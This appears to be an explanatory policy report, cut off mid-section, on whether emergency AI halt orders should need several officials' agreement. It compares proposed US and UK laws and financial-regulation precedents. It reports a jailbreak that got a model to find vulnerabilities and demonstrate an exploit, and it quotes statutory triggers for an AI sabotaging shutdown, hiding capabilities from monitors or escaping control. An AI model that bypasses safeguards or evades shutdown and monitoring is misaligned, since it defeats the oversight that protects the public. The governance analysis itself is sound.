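# Requiring several officials to agree before an emergency AI halt

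## Emergency AI halt orders and the bills that would allow them

An AI halt order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of an AI model. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed laws that would allow such orders in an emergency. The American bills concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, which bills usually define by the computing power or money used to train them. Any such law must either let one official decide or require several officials or bodies to agree before the order takes effect.

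The three activities in that definition can happen separately. Development mostly means training, the weeks or months of computation in which a developer sets the numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. Deployment means giving outsiders access, for instance through an app or a programming interface. Internal use means that the developer's own staff run the model, often well before any release and sometimes without one. A company ordered to withdraw a model from the public could therefore keep using it to write code and keep training its successor. That order might be enough if the danger lay in what customers could do with the model, but it would not help if the developer had lost control of the model, which can happen without any customers.

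A signatory, or key, is an official or body whose agreement the law requires. This agreement is called concurrence, and the order has no legal force without it, so a signatory can stop an order by doing nothing. Consultation, a term that appears close to concurrence in statutes, is much weaker. It is a duty to ask for another official's view but not to follow it, so an order can be issued the same day over that official's objections. A bill may therefore name four officials but have only one signatory, if it requires only consultation with the other three.

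Officials with the power to halt AI in an emergency might order a halt that no emergency justifies, by mistake or in bad faith, or they might refuse a justified halt or order it too late. Requiring a second signatory makes unjustified halts less likely, because the official who wants the order has to persuade somebody else, but it makes missed or late halts more likely for the same reason. How much each risk changes depends on who the signatories are, what they know and how quickly they can answer.

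### The export controls of June 2026

The United States came closest to an emergency AI halt in June 2026, acting without a statute written for the purpose. On 9 June the AI developer Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code demonstrating how to exploit one.

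According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

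By Friday morning the matter had reached top White House officials. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, reported a meeting that included Bessent, the White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and the chief of staff Susie Wiles. Officials also spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but offering no further details. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Fortune (2026) reported the account of the administration's adviser David Sacks, who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that officials had imposed the controls reluctantly.

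The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Because US export rules treat giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export, the requirement covered foreign nationals living in America and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for all users worldwide. The order's terms, as Anthropic described them, did not restrict training or use by the company's American employees.

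Several senior officials took part in this decision, but the law required only one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, explained why at a House hearing in July. Under American export control law, the State, Defense and Energy departments already review ordinary licence applications. Lutnick had instead used an emergency route, an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler said that such letters need no formal sign-off from the other three departments, and S&P Global (2026) reported his confirmation that no interagency review had taken place.

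A second signature may well not have changed the result, because officials who already agree will sign. The Treasury Secretary was himself pressing Anthropic. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A concurrence rule would certainly have made a second person answerable for the evidence, however.

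Whether this halt was wrongful is still disputed. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its older and less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom the company had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. This evidence comes from Anthropic and someone it chose to consult, but it is specific and other laboratories could check it. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". An administration official had told Axios that other models did not count as threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On that view, the worry was about what the model could do without its safeguards, and Anthropic's tests of what had got past them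 do not quite address that. The letter gave no details that would let an outsider decide.

The government backed down in stages. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for release to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*) but kept Fable 5 restricted. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

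Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was being made through private letters to single companies. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

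### Consultation in the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, lawmakers introduced two bipartisan bills in the House of Representatives that would write a power to halt AI into law. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that lawmakers had a recent example in mind, an OpenAI model's inadvertent attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Neither bill requires a second official to agree to a halt.

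The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order an emergency AI halt, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to determine, "in consultation with" the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred.

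That phrase involves three senior officials but requires only one to sign. The bill has no rule for what happens if the other two disagree, sets no deadline for their answers, and does not require anyone to write down their views or send them to Congress. The consultation requirement also covers only the determination that an incident has occurred. After making that determination, the Secretary alone decides whether to suspend a few accounts or shut down the whole model, though the action must be proportionate. An intelligence chief who agreed that an incident had occurred but thought a full shutdown reckless would have no formal opportunity to object.

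Most of the restraint in the bill comes from its trigger. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives Lieu's aim as preventing catastrophic harm, yet the Secretary could act only after an incident, never on a forecast of one. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
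- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of the four requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the Secretary could still act before a catastrophe if a warning sign met one of the other three. The last could be very broad, since AI systems fairly often pursue unintended goals in small ways, and a determined Secretary could count many of these cases as incidents. However, the bill excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled setting) or other structured tests. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by stress-testing the model, so the finding that set off the June controls would probably not have let the Secretary use this power.

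The bill also leaves unclear whether an order could stop training. It lists stopping inference (running a trained model to produce answers), ending user access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down, but not halting training. The list is open-ended, so a Secretary might argue that halting a training run was a proportionate response to an incident, but a company would have a good argument against that. The definition of a covered entity matters more, because it includes only firms that offer the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, using systems whose training computation would cost over $100 million at market prices. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself, and sold nothing else that qualified, would fall outside the bill unless the Secretary changed the definition by rule.

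The checks on the Secretary come after an order is issued. A company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force while the petition is pending. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the petition is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A company that disobeys could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no date on which an order lapses, so a halt could last until the Secretary or a court ended it.

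The bill had not become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, newly chosen as chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. A bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

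### One signatory in the FRONTIER Act

The other House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is more carefully drafted and more explicit about who would hold the power. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An order could cover the whole of an activity or only particular users, purposes or channels of access. Unless it provided otherwise, it would also apply to modified copies of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

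Before deciding, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new officer whom the Secretary would appoint. Under the text, no consultation shall "condition the exercise of such authority on the concurrence of the Under Secretary", so the Secretary can act even if the Under Secretary disagrees. The Secretary has to consult only this subordinate, and no other department has a part in the decision.

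The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. These thresholds are higher than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, but the Secretary can act before anyone is hurt or any incident occurs. The power would therefore cover dangers that Lieu's bill would miss, but its use would depend entirely on one official's prediction.

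Section 8 handles the risk of error mainly through time limits. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lapses after at most 45 days unless the Secretary follows it up. The Secretary can issue this order on a preliminary determination, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against substantially the same conduct without materially different facts.

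The developer can apply for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the application. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, also decides the case. A developer that applied on day 10 might wait until day 40 for a ruling, and the order would lapse on day 45 unless the Secretary had issued a final order by then.

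A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding based on the current facts. The Secretary must withdraw all or part of an order once the risk has passed or the developer has met its conditions. If a developer asks for a withdrawal, the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days.

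No court could review or suspend a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the final order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge ruled otherwise, and appeals would go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

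These periods are long compared with the events of June 2026, when the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under section 8, one provisional order would have covered the whole episode, which could have ended before the Secretary had to rule on a hearing and before a judge could hear any ordinary complaint. Anthropic would still have benefited, because the Secretary would have had to describe with reasonable particularity the acts or circumstances creating the danger and state what would end the order. By the company's account, the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the government's concern. The Secretary would also have had to argue that a jailbreak of that kind put more than 50 lives or $1 billion of property at imminent risk.

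Under the exclusivity clause, Section 8 would be the only means by which any federal department or officer, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken on that ground by any other route would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. The clause seems to be a response to June, when officials used export controls because they were available. The government could still try to avoid the clause by citing another ground, such as ordinary export policy. Courts would also probably struggle to police informal pressure. Wingrove and Metz reported that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model, also in June, after the administration requested it without issuing an order.

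The clause also means that no other official can order a halt if the Commerce Secretary declines to. A Homeland Security Secretary with better information about an attack, or an intelligence chief with a source inside a foreign laboratory, could only try to persuade the Commerce Secretary. The bill would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation, which is a licensed private assessor. An assessor that concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then have to consider an order, but would not have to issue one. Single-signatory rules are usually defended as the quick option, which they are when the signatory wants to act. If the Secretary is reluctant and a necessary halt is missed, nobody else in government has the authority to correct it, although the President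 could pressure or replace the Secretary.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and also to the science committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee in September. It faces the same January deadline as Lieu's bill.

### One Secretary of State in amendment NC12

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy. It would not create these powers directly. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled the amendment with eleven Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent sponsors. As of 3 June 2026, the House of Commons had not yet considered it.

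The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things: that a network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. This trigger falls between the two American ones. Something must already have gone wrong, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, but the minister could act before a catastrophe happens, as in the FRONTIER Act. The clause does not mention training among the things a minister could stop. It also does not cover a model in purely internal use, because it counts an AI system as deployed only if a substantial number of people in the country, or the operators of essential services, can use it. Closing a data centre would still stop any training or internal use inside it,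 along with everything else the building was doing for its other customers.

The clause does not require the minister to get anyone's agreement or consult anyone before giving the order. To prepare for an order, operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, keep secure channels open to the minister and run regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to complete an incident report and put preventive measures in place before restarting. If an operator broke these rules, the regulations could let the minister close premises or turn systems off, and the operator could then ask the High Court to cancel those steps or order compensation. The clause does not give operators a similar right to apply to the court against the original shutdown order.

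Parliament becomes involved only after the Secretary of State gives a direction. Within seven days of giving it, the Secretary of State must lay a report before Parliament setting out the direction and the reasons for it, and must take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause does not provide for a vote, and the shutdown would stand even if both Houses opposed it.

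## Ways to share a decision, from consultation to joint findings

The two House bills and the British amendment would each let one official order a halt alone. A legislator who wanted others to share the decision could borrow from American financial and health law, where Congress has used at least seven arrangements. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are notice, consultation, non-objection, recommendation followed by decision, prior approval, joint finding and a vote. They differ in who can block an order, what happens when an official does not answer, and who is accountable for the result. The rule on silence can matter a great deal in an emergency, when an official may be asleep, travelling or undecided.

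### Notice and consultation

Notice is a duty to tell another official about an order. That official cannot block the order, which stands even if they don't respond, and whoever issued it is solely responsible for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a copy of each order must be sent to Congress within three days. Notice can be given after the order is issued, so it need not delay the order.

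A consultation rule requires an official to ask others before ordering a halt but lets the official ignore their answer, as the Homeland Security Secretary could under the AI Kill Switch Act. If no answer comes, an official who waited a reasonable time has probably met the requirement, though a court might have to decide how long is reasonable. Consultation also makes blame a little harder to assign. If a halt turned out to be a mistake, the Secretary could point out that two colleagues had heard the plan beforehand, and they could reply, correctly, that they had no power to stop it. Requiring their advice to be published would settle that argument, but it might make the advice more guarded.

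### Non-objection and the closing of the stock exchanges

Under a non-objection rule, a second official can block an order but does not have to endorse it. In the simplest version, the order takes effect unless that official objects within, say, 12 hours. The halt therefore goes ahead even if the second official is absent or hesitant. The official who issued the order is responsible for it, and the second is responsible only for not objecting.

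Under American law, the President's silence blocks a stock market closure, even though the law is phrased in terms of non-objection. Under the U.S. Code's *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (1988), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, can suspend trading in a single security for up to 10 business days without asking anyone. It can also suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 calendar days, but that order takes effect only after the SEC has notified the President and the President has replied that he or she "does not disapprove".

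The 1988 text also had a middle tier, which Congress has since revised. In a major market disturbance, the SEC could change or suspend market rules by itself for up to 10 business days, including any extensions, unless the President ended the order sooner. The SEC could thus suspend one stock without the President, and the President could cancel its emergency rules, but a general closure required the President's reply. An AI statute could use a similar scale, letting one Secretary suspend a few accounts but requiring a second official's reply to shut down a whole model.

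A scale like this works only if officials cannot extend the smaller power by using it repeatedly. The SEC once suspended trading in one company's stock for over a year by issuing consecutive 10-day orders. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that practice in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978).

### Recommendation and prior approval

Under a recommendation rule, one body proposes an action and another decides whether to take it. If the law requires the recommendation first, either body can block the action by refusing or failing to act. The body that decides is formally responsible, but a written recommendation shows who started the process and on what evidence. The rule for seizing a failing financial firm begins with such recommendations.

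A recommendation that is not a precondition has much less force. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can recommend new rules to a regulator, which is free to reject them. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) found that the Council had used this procedure once in 15 years, in 2012, to propose reforms of money market funds. The SEC's chair had reportedly asked for the recommendation because a majority of the SEC's commissioners would not vote for the reforms. The SEC later adopted new rules, so a nonbinding recommendation may have helped persuade a reluctant agency, though one case is weak evidence.

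With prior approval, one official proposes the order and another must say yes before it takes effect. The second official can block it by refusing or by not answering, and both are responsible for the result. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, needs the Treasury Secretary's prior approval for emergency lending programmes. Approval commits an official to more than section 12(k) does, because a President who "does not disapprove" has only agreed not to block the order. But an approving official can usually rely on facts gathered by others, and could in principle answer within minutes.

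### Joint findings on the banks' living wills

A joint finding requires more of the second body, which must reach the same factual conclusion itself. The best record of how this works comes from reviews of resolution plans, or living wills. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, requires large banks to describe in these plans how they could go through bankruptcy without damaging the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, review the plans separately but coordinate on key aspects, according to GAO's *Resolution Plans*, a report by Congress's audit office.

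The Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019) defines two grades of weakness. A deficiency is a weakness that both agencies find could undermine the plan's feasibility. When they jointly determine that a plan is not credible, or would not facilitate an orderly bankruptcy, the bank normally has 90 days to submit a revised one. If the revision fails, the agencies can jointly impose stricter financial requirements or restrict the bank's growth and activities. If the bank has still not fixed the plan two years after that, they can order it to sell assets or operations. A shortcoming raises questions about the plan, but at least one agency does not consider it a deficiency. The bank has to address it by its next regular plan but faces no immediate sanction.

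On 13 April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they disagreed about the resolution plans of two large American banks. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) covered eight banks. The agencies agreed that the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo failed the legal test. Only the FDIC found that Goldman Sachs's plan failed, and only the Federal Reserve found that Morgan Stanley's did. Neither agency failed Citigroup's plan. Each agency's board had voted unanimously, so the disagreement was between the two agencies.

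The five banks had until 1 October 2016 to correct their plans or face possible sanctions. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had until July 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, their weaknesses counted only as shortcomings because the agencies had made no joint findings on them. The disagreement gave the two banks nine more months and removed the immediate threat of restrictions, but they still had to fix the problems. The public could also see which agency had judged each bank more harshly.

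In December 2016 the agencies agreed that four of the five banks had corrected their deficiencies but that Wells Fargo had corrected only one of its three. They therefore barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). The bank filed a better plan in March 2017, and the agencies lifted the restrictions the next month, as the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017) recorded.

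Under the current regulation, such restrictions end only when both agencies determine that the bank has fixed its plan. Because both must also agree to impose a restriction, either agency can prevent one from starting or keep an existing one in place. If an AI law copied this rule, one agency could prolong a halt that it could not have started by itself. A drafter who wanted to prevent that could let either agency end the halt, or make it lapse unless both renewed it. The regulation also specifies what happens when the agencies do not act on certain requests. Banks can ask to skip part of the planning work, and a request counts as denied if the agencies have not jointly approved it by a fixed date.

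The agencies split again in 2024, over how serious a problem at Citigroup was. They had asked the bank to recalculate the effects of winding down its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets or prices) under changed assumptions. In a joint letter, the Federal Reserve (2024) and the FDIC told the bank that its systems could not take in updated scenarios, and that unreliable data had contributed to materially inaccurate estimates of the capital and cash it would need. The FDIC considered this a deficiency and the Federal Reserve a shortcoming. Under the rule described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024), a plan has a shortcoming when the agencies disagree in this way. Citigroup had to send a timetable for repairs by September 2024 but could show the finished work in its July 2025 plan, about a year after the letter. A joint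 finding of deficiency would normally have required a revised plan within 90 days.

The FDIC's own board was divided this time. In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill*, Hill (2024) explained that he voted against the deficiency because the data problems were longstanding, supervisors were already pursuing them through enforcement actions, and management was working through a multiyear repair. In a May 2026 letter, the Federal Reserve (2026) and the FDIC accepted that Citigroup had fixed the disputed weakness, though a broader data problem from its 2021 plan remained open. This outcome fits the milder view, but it does not show which agency was right, because Citigroup never had to use the plan in a failure.

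These cases are good evidence of the legal effect of a split between two agencies, but not of how quickly the agencies could agree in an emergency, because the regulation normally allows them 12 months to send a bank their findings.

### Votes in the Oversight Council

A vote can be easier or harder to pass than a joint finding, depending on how many members vote and how many must agree. The Oversight Council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, it can designate a financial firm that is not a bank as systemically important, which puts the firm under Federal Reserve supervision. With all ten seats filled, that takes seven votes, so any four members can block a designation, and the Treasury Secretary can block one alone. If the threshold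 is two-thirds of the voting members rather than of the votes cast, an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

The Council's emergency powers follow different voting rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. If two-thirds of the members find that a bank with over $250 billion in assets poses a grave threat to financial stability, the Federal Reserve may restrict its products and activities. No single member can veto that finding, but the Federal Reserve still decides whether to act. Another power lets the Council deny federal assistance to institutions that deal in swaps, a kind of derivative. This takes two-thirds of the votes, including those of the Treasury Secretary, the Federal Reserve chair and the FDIC chair, so each of the three can block it. The Council has never used either power.

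Responsibility for a vote is divided among many members. Each regulator's head decides how to vote, even if a board or commission runs the agency and most of its members disagree. This is quicker than calling every board together, but it skips the kind of debate inside each agency that preceded the living-will decisions. The Treasury Secretary is the easiest member to hold to account, because no designation can pass without the Secretary's vote and the Secretary sets the agenda in practice.

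The Council designated four firms in 2013 and 2014. A court cancelled one designation in 2016, and the Council withdrew the other three by late 2018 under the same two-thirds rule. The Congressional Research Service found the decision to release one of them, the insurer Prudential, hard to assess because much of the evidence was secret and the firm's total assets had grown since its designation. A member whose vote is required can thus block an action that most colleagues want, but cannot ensure that the Council's reasons stay the same when its membership changes.

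### When any one of several findings is enough

In a joint finding the law connects the agencies' conclusions with "and". It can also connect them with "or", so that any one of several officials can satisfy the condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works under such a rule when it authorises unapproved medicines in an emergency. The process can start with any of four determinations, according to the FDA's *Summary of Process for EUA Issuance*:

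- a military emergency, determined by the Defense Secretary;
- a domestic emergency, determined by the Homeland Security Secretary;
- a public health emergency, determined by the Health and Human Services (HHS) Secretary;
- a material threat, also determined by the Homeland Security Secretary.

In the first three cases, a significant potential for an emergency is enough. No Secretary can veto another's determination or block it by staying silent.

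A determination does not release a medicine, and the procedure is harder to finish than to open. The HHS Secretary must next declare that circumstances justify emergency authorisations, and can block the process by declining. The FDA then consults three other health officials and decides whether to authorise the particular product. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA’s Related Authorities* (2018) lists four conditions that must all hold at this stage: the threat can cause serious or life-threatening disease, the product may be effective against it, the benefits outweigh the risks, and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

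The first two steps can happen on the same day when one official takes both. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* records that the HHS Secretary's determination and declaration on New World screwworm, a parasite of animals, both took effect on 18 August 2025. The steps took longer in 2018, when two departments shared them. The Defense Secretary made a determination about battlefield injuries on 7 June, and HHS issued its declaration 32 days later, on 9 July, the same day the FDA authorised a freeze-dried plasma product. After a Defense determination, HHS must decide within 45 days whether to make a declaration, according to the FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* (2026).

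A halt law with a similar opening step would let whichever department first saw a danger start the process. If the law also set a short deadline, the Commerce Secretary would at least have to give other departments a formal answer, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could ignore them. If the finding itself authorised the halt, with no further decision, several officials could each act alone, which would make missed halts less likely and wrongful ones more likely.

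### Two agencies that disagree about imminence

Suppose a law allows a halt only if a model poses a catastrophic risk and the risk is imminent, as the FRONTIER Act would. The Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security examine the same model and agree that it could help attackers disable a power grid. Commerce believes an attack could come within days and wants a halt order. Homeland Security believes any known group would need several months before it could use the model this way. In the table, Commerce proposes the order, and Homeland Security's share in the decision depends on the rule.

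| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Notice | Commerce halts the model and informs Homeland Security. |
| Consultation | Commerce can halt the model after hearing the objection. |
| Non-objection, silence permits | No halt if Homeland Security objects in time. The halt goes ahead if it misses the deadline. |
| Non-objection, reply required | No halt unless Homeland Security replies that it does not disapprove. |
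| Commerce recommends, Homeland Security decides | No halt, because Homeland Security does not find the risk imminent. |
| Prior approval | No halt unless Homeland Security approves despite its doubts. |
| Joint finding | No halt. The agencies agree on the danger but not on its imminence. |
| Two-thirds vote of five agencies | A halt if the other three agencies side with Commerce. |
| The same vote, with Homeland Security required in the majority | No halt, even if the other four agencies agree. |
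| Any one agency's finding | Commerce's finding is enough to satisfy the condition, though the law may leave the halt itself to another official. |

Homeland Security has the most room for compromise under non-objection and prior approval. Its officials might doubt that an attack is days away but let the order through because they think waiting is too dangerous. They could not do this under a joint finding, because they would have to certify something they do not believe. That requirement is useful if Commerce has exaggerated the evidence, but it could also block a short halt that both agencies would accept as a precaution, simply because they disagree about the likely date of an attack.

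The living-will rule suggests one way to use partial agreement. Both agencies in this case accept that the model is dangerous, much as both regulators accepted that Citigroup's calculations were unreliable. A law could let that shared finding trigger a lesser measure, such as limits on who may use the model, and reserve a full halt for when both agree that the danger is imminent. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed, the technical means might already exist, since the bill would require developers to be able to throttle or suspend their systems as well as shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The lesser measure would have to take effect quickly, because a developer with a dangerous model could not safely have the year or so that Citigroup had to fix its weakness.

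Another option is to require agencies to agree that a model is dangerous but let one agency judge whether the danger is imminent. In the test case, Commerce could have ordered the halt if the law had let it judge imminence, but Homeland Security would still have had to confirm that the model was dangerous. The drawback is that a single agency would decide imminence, which is harder for outsiders to check than danger because it is a forecast.

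## The three-body agreement needed to seize a failing financial firm

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the US government seize failing financial firms under a power called the orderly liquidation authority. Two boards must each recommend the seizure by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary must then agree. If the firm objects, a judge has a short time to block the seizure.

The law was a response to the choices officials faced in September 2008, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis*. They failed to find a buyer for the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and its bankruptcy on 15 September helped set off a $300 billion run on money market funds. A day later the Federal Reserve announced an $85 billion credit line to save the insurer AIG. Officials already had an alternative to bankruptcy and bailout for ordinary banks.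 The FDIC could take over a failed bank as its receiver, protect the insured deposits and sell the rest. Title II lets the FDIC do much the same with bank holding companies and other large financial firms, but only to wind them down, not to keep them in business.

### From recommendation to determination

*Systemic risk determination* (12 U.S.C. § 5383) lets the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board start the process themselves. If the Treasury Secretary asks them to, they must consider whether to recommend a seizure. The section sets no deadline for their answer, so a board can block a seizure by repeatedly postponing its vote as well as by voting no.

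Each board needs the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, a total that includes absent members but not vacant seats. In March 2023, the FDIC had five directors and the Federal Reserve had six governors, so a recommendation would have needed four votes on each board, and two FDIC directors could have blocked it.

In their written recommendation, the boards must assess whether the firm is in default or in danger of it, and how its default would affect financial stability and poorer communities. They must propose what the government should do and estimate the effects on creditors and shareholders. They must also assess the chances of a private rescue and explain why bankruptcy would not be appropriate. An AI law could similarly require signatories to explain why a voluntary withdrawal or an ordinary enforcement action would not be enough.

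The Secretary must consult the President but does not need the President's agreement. To go ahead, the Secretary has to determine seven things:

- the firm is in default or in danger of default;
- its failure under ordinary insolvency law would seriously harm American financial stability;
- no viable private alternative would prevent the default;
- the effects on creditors, shareholders and others are appropriate, given the benefit to stability;
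- the seizure would prevent or reduce the harm, taking into account its cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness;
- a federal regulator has ordered the firm to convert all the convertible debt covered by that regulator's order;
- the firm meets the legal definition of a financial company.

A finding that a firm is "in danger of default" is a forecast, like a finding of imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act. It covers a firm that will probably file for bankruptcy soon, run out of capital, owe more than it owns or become unable to pay its bills. Officials can get these forecasts wrong, but they can at least start from accounts that the firm already has to keep.

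The law requires the Secretary to act after making all seven determinations. Congressional leaders and committees must be notified within 24 hours of the FDIC's appointment, the FDIC must report within 60 days, and GAO must review the decision. The section requires no such report when a board refuses to recommend a seizure or the Secretary rejects a recommendation, so Congress might never learn that officials had considered a seizure but failed to act.

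### Different signatories for brokers and insurers

The SEC replaces the FDIC as a signatory if the firm or its largest American subsidiary is a securities broker or dealer. Two-thirds of the SEC's serving commissioners and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must then agree. They must consult the FDIC but can go ahead over its objections. The FDIC would still be the receiver, so it could end up running a liquidation it had advised against.

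For insurers, the director of the Federal Insurance Office takes the FDIC's place. This is a weaker check, because the office is part of the Treasury and the Treasury Secretary appoints its director. The insurance company itself goes through liquidation or rehabilitation under state law. If the state regulator has not gone to court within 60 days of the Secretary's determination, the FDIC can file the case instead. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable backup if the Commerce Secretary fails to act.

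An AI law could also choose its signatories by subject. For example, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency could sign for cyberattacks and the health department for biological weapons. The choice would be harder than in finance, where last year's accounts show which subsidiary is largest. One model might pose both dangers, and officials could lose time arguing over whose signature the law required.

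### A firm that objects

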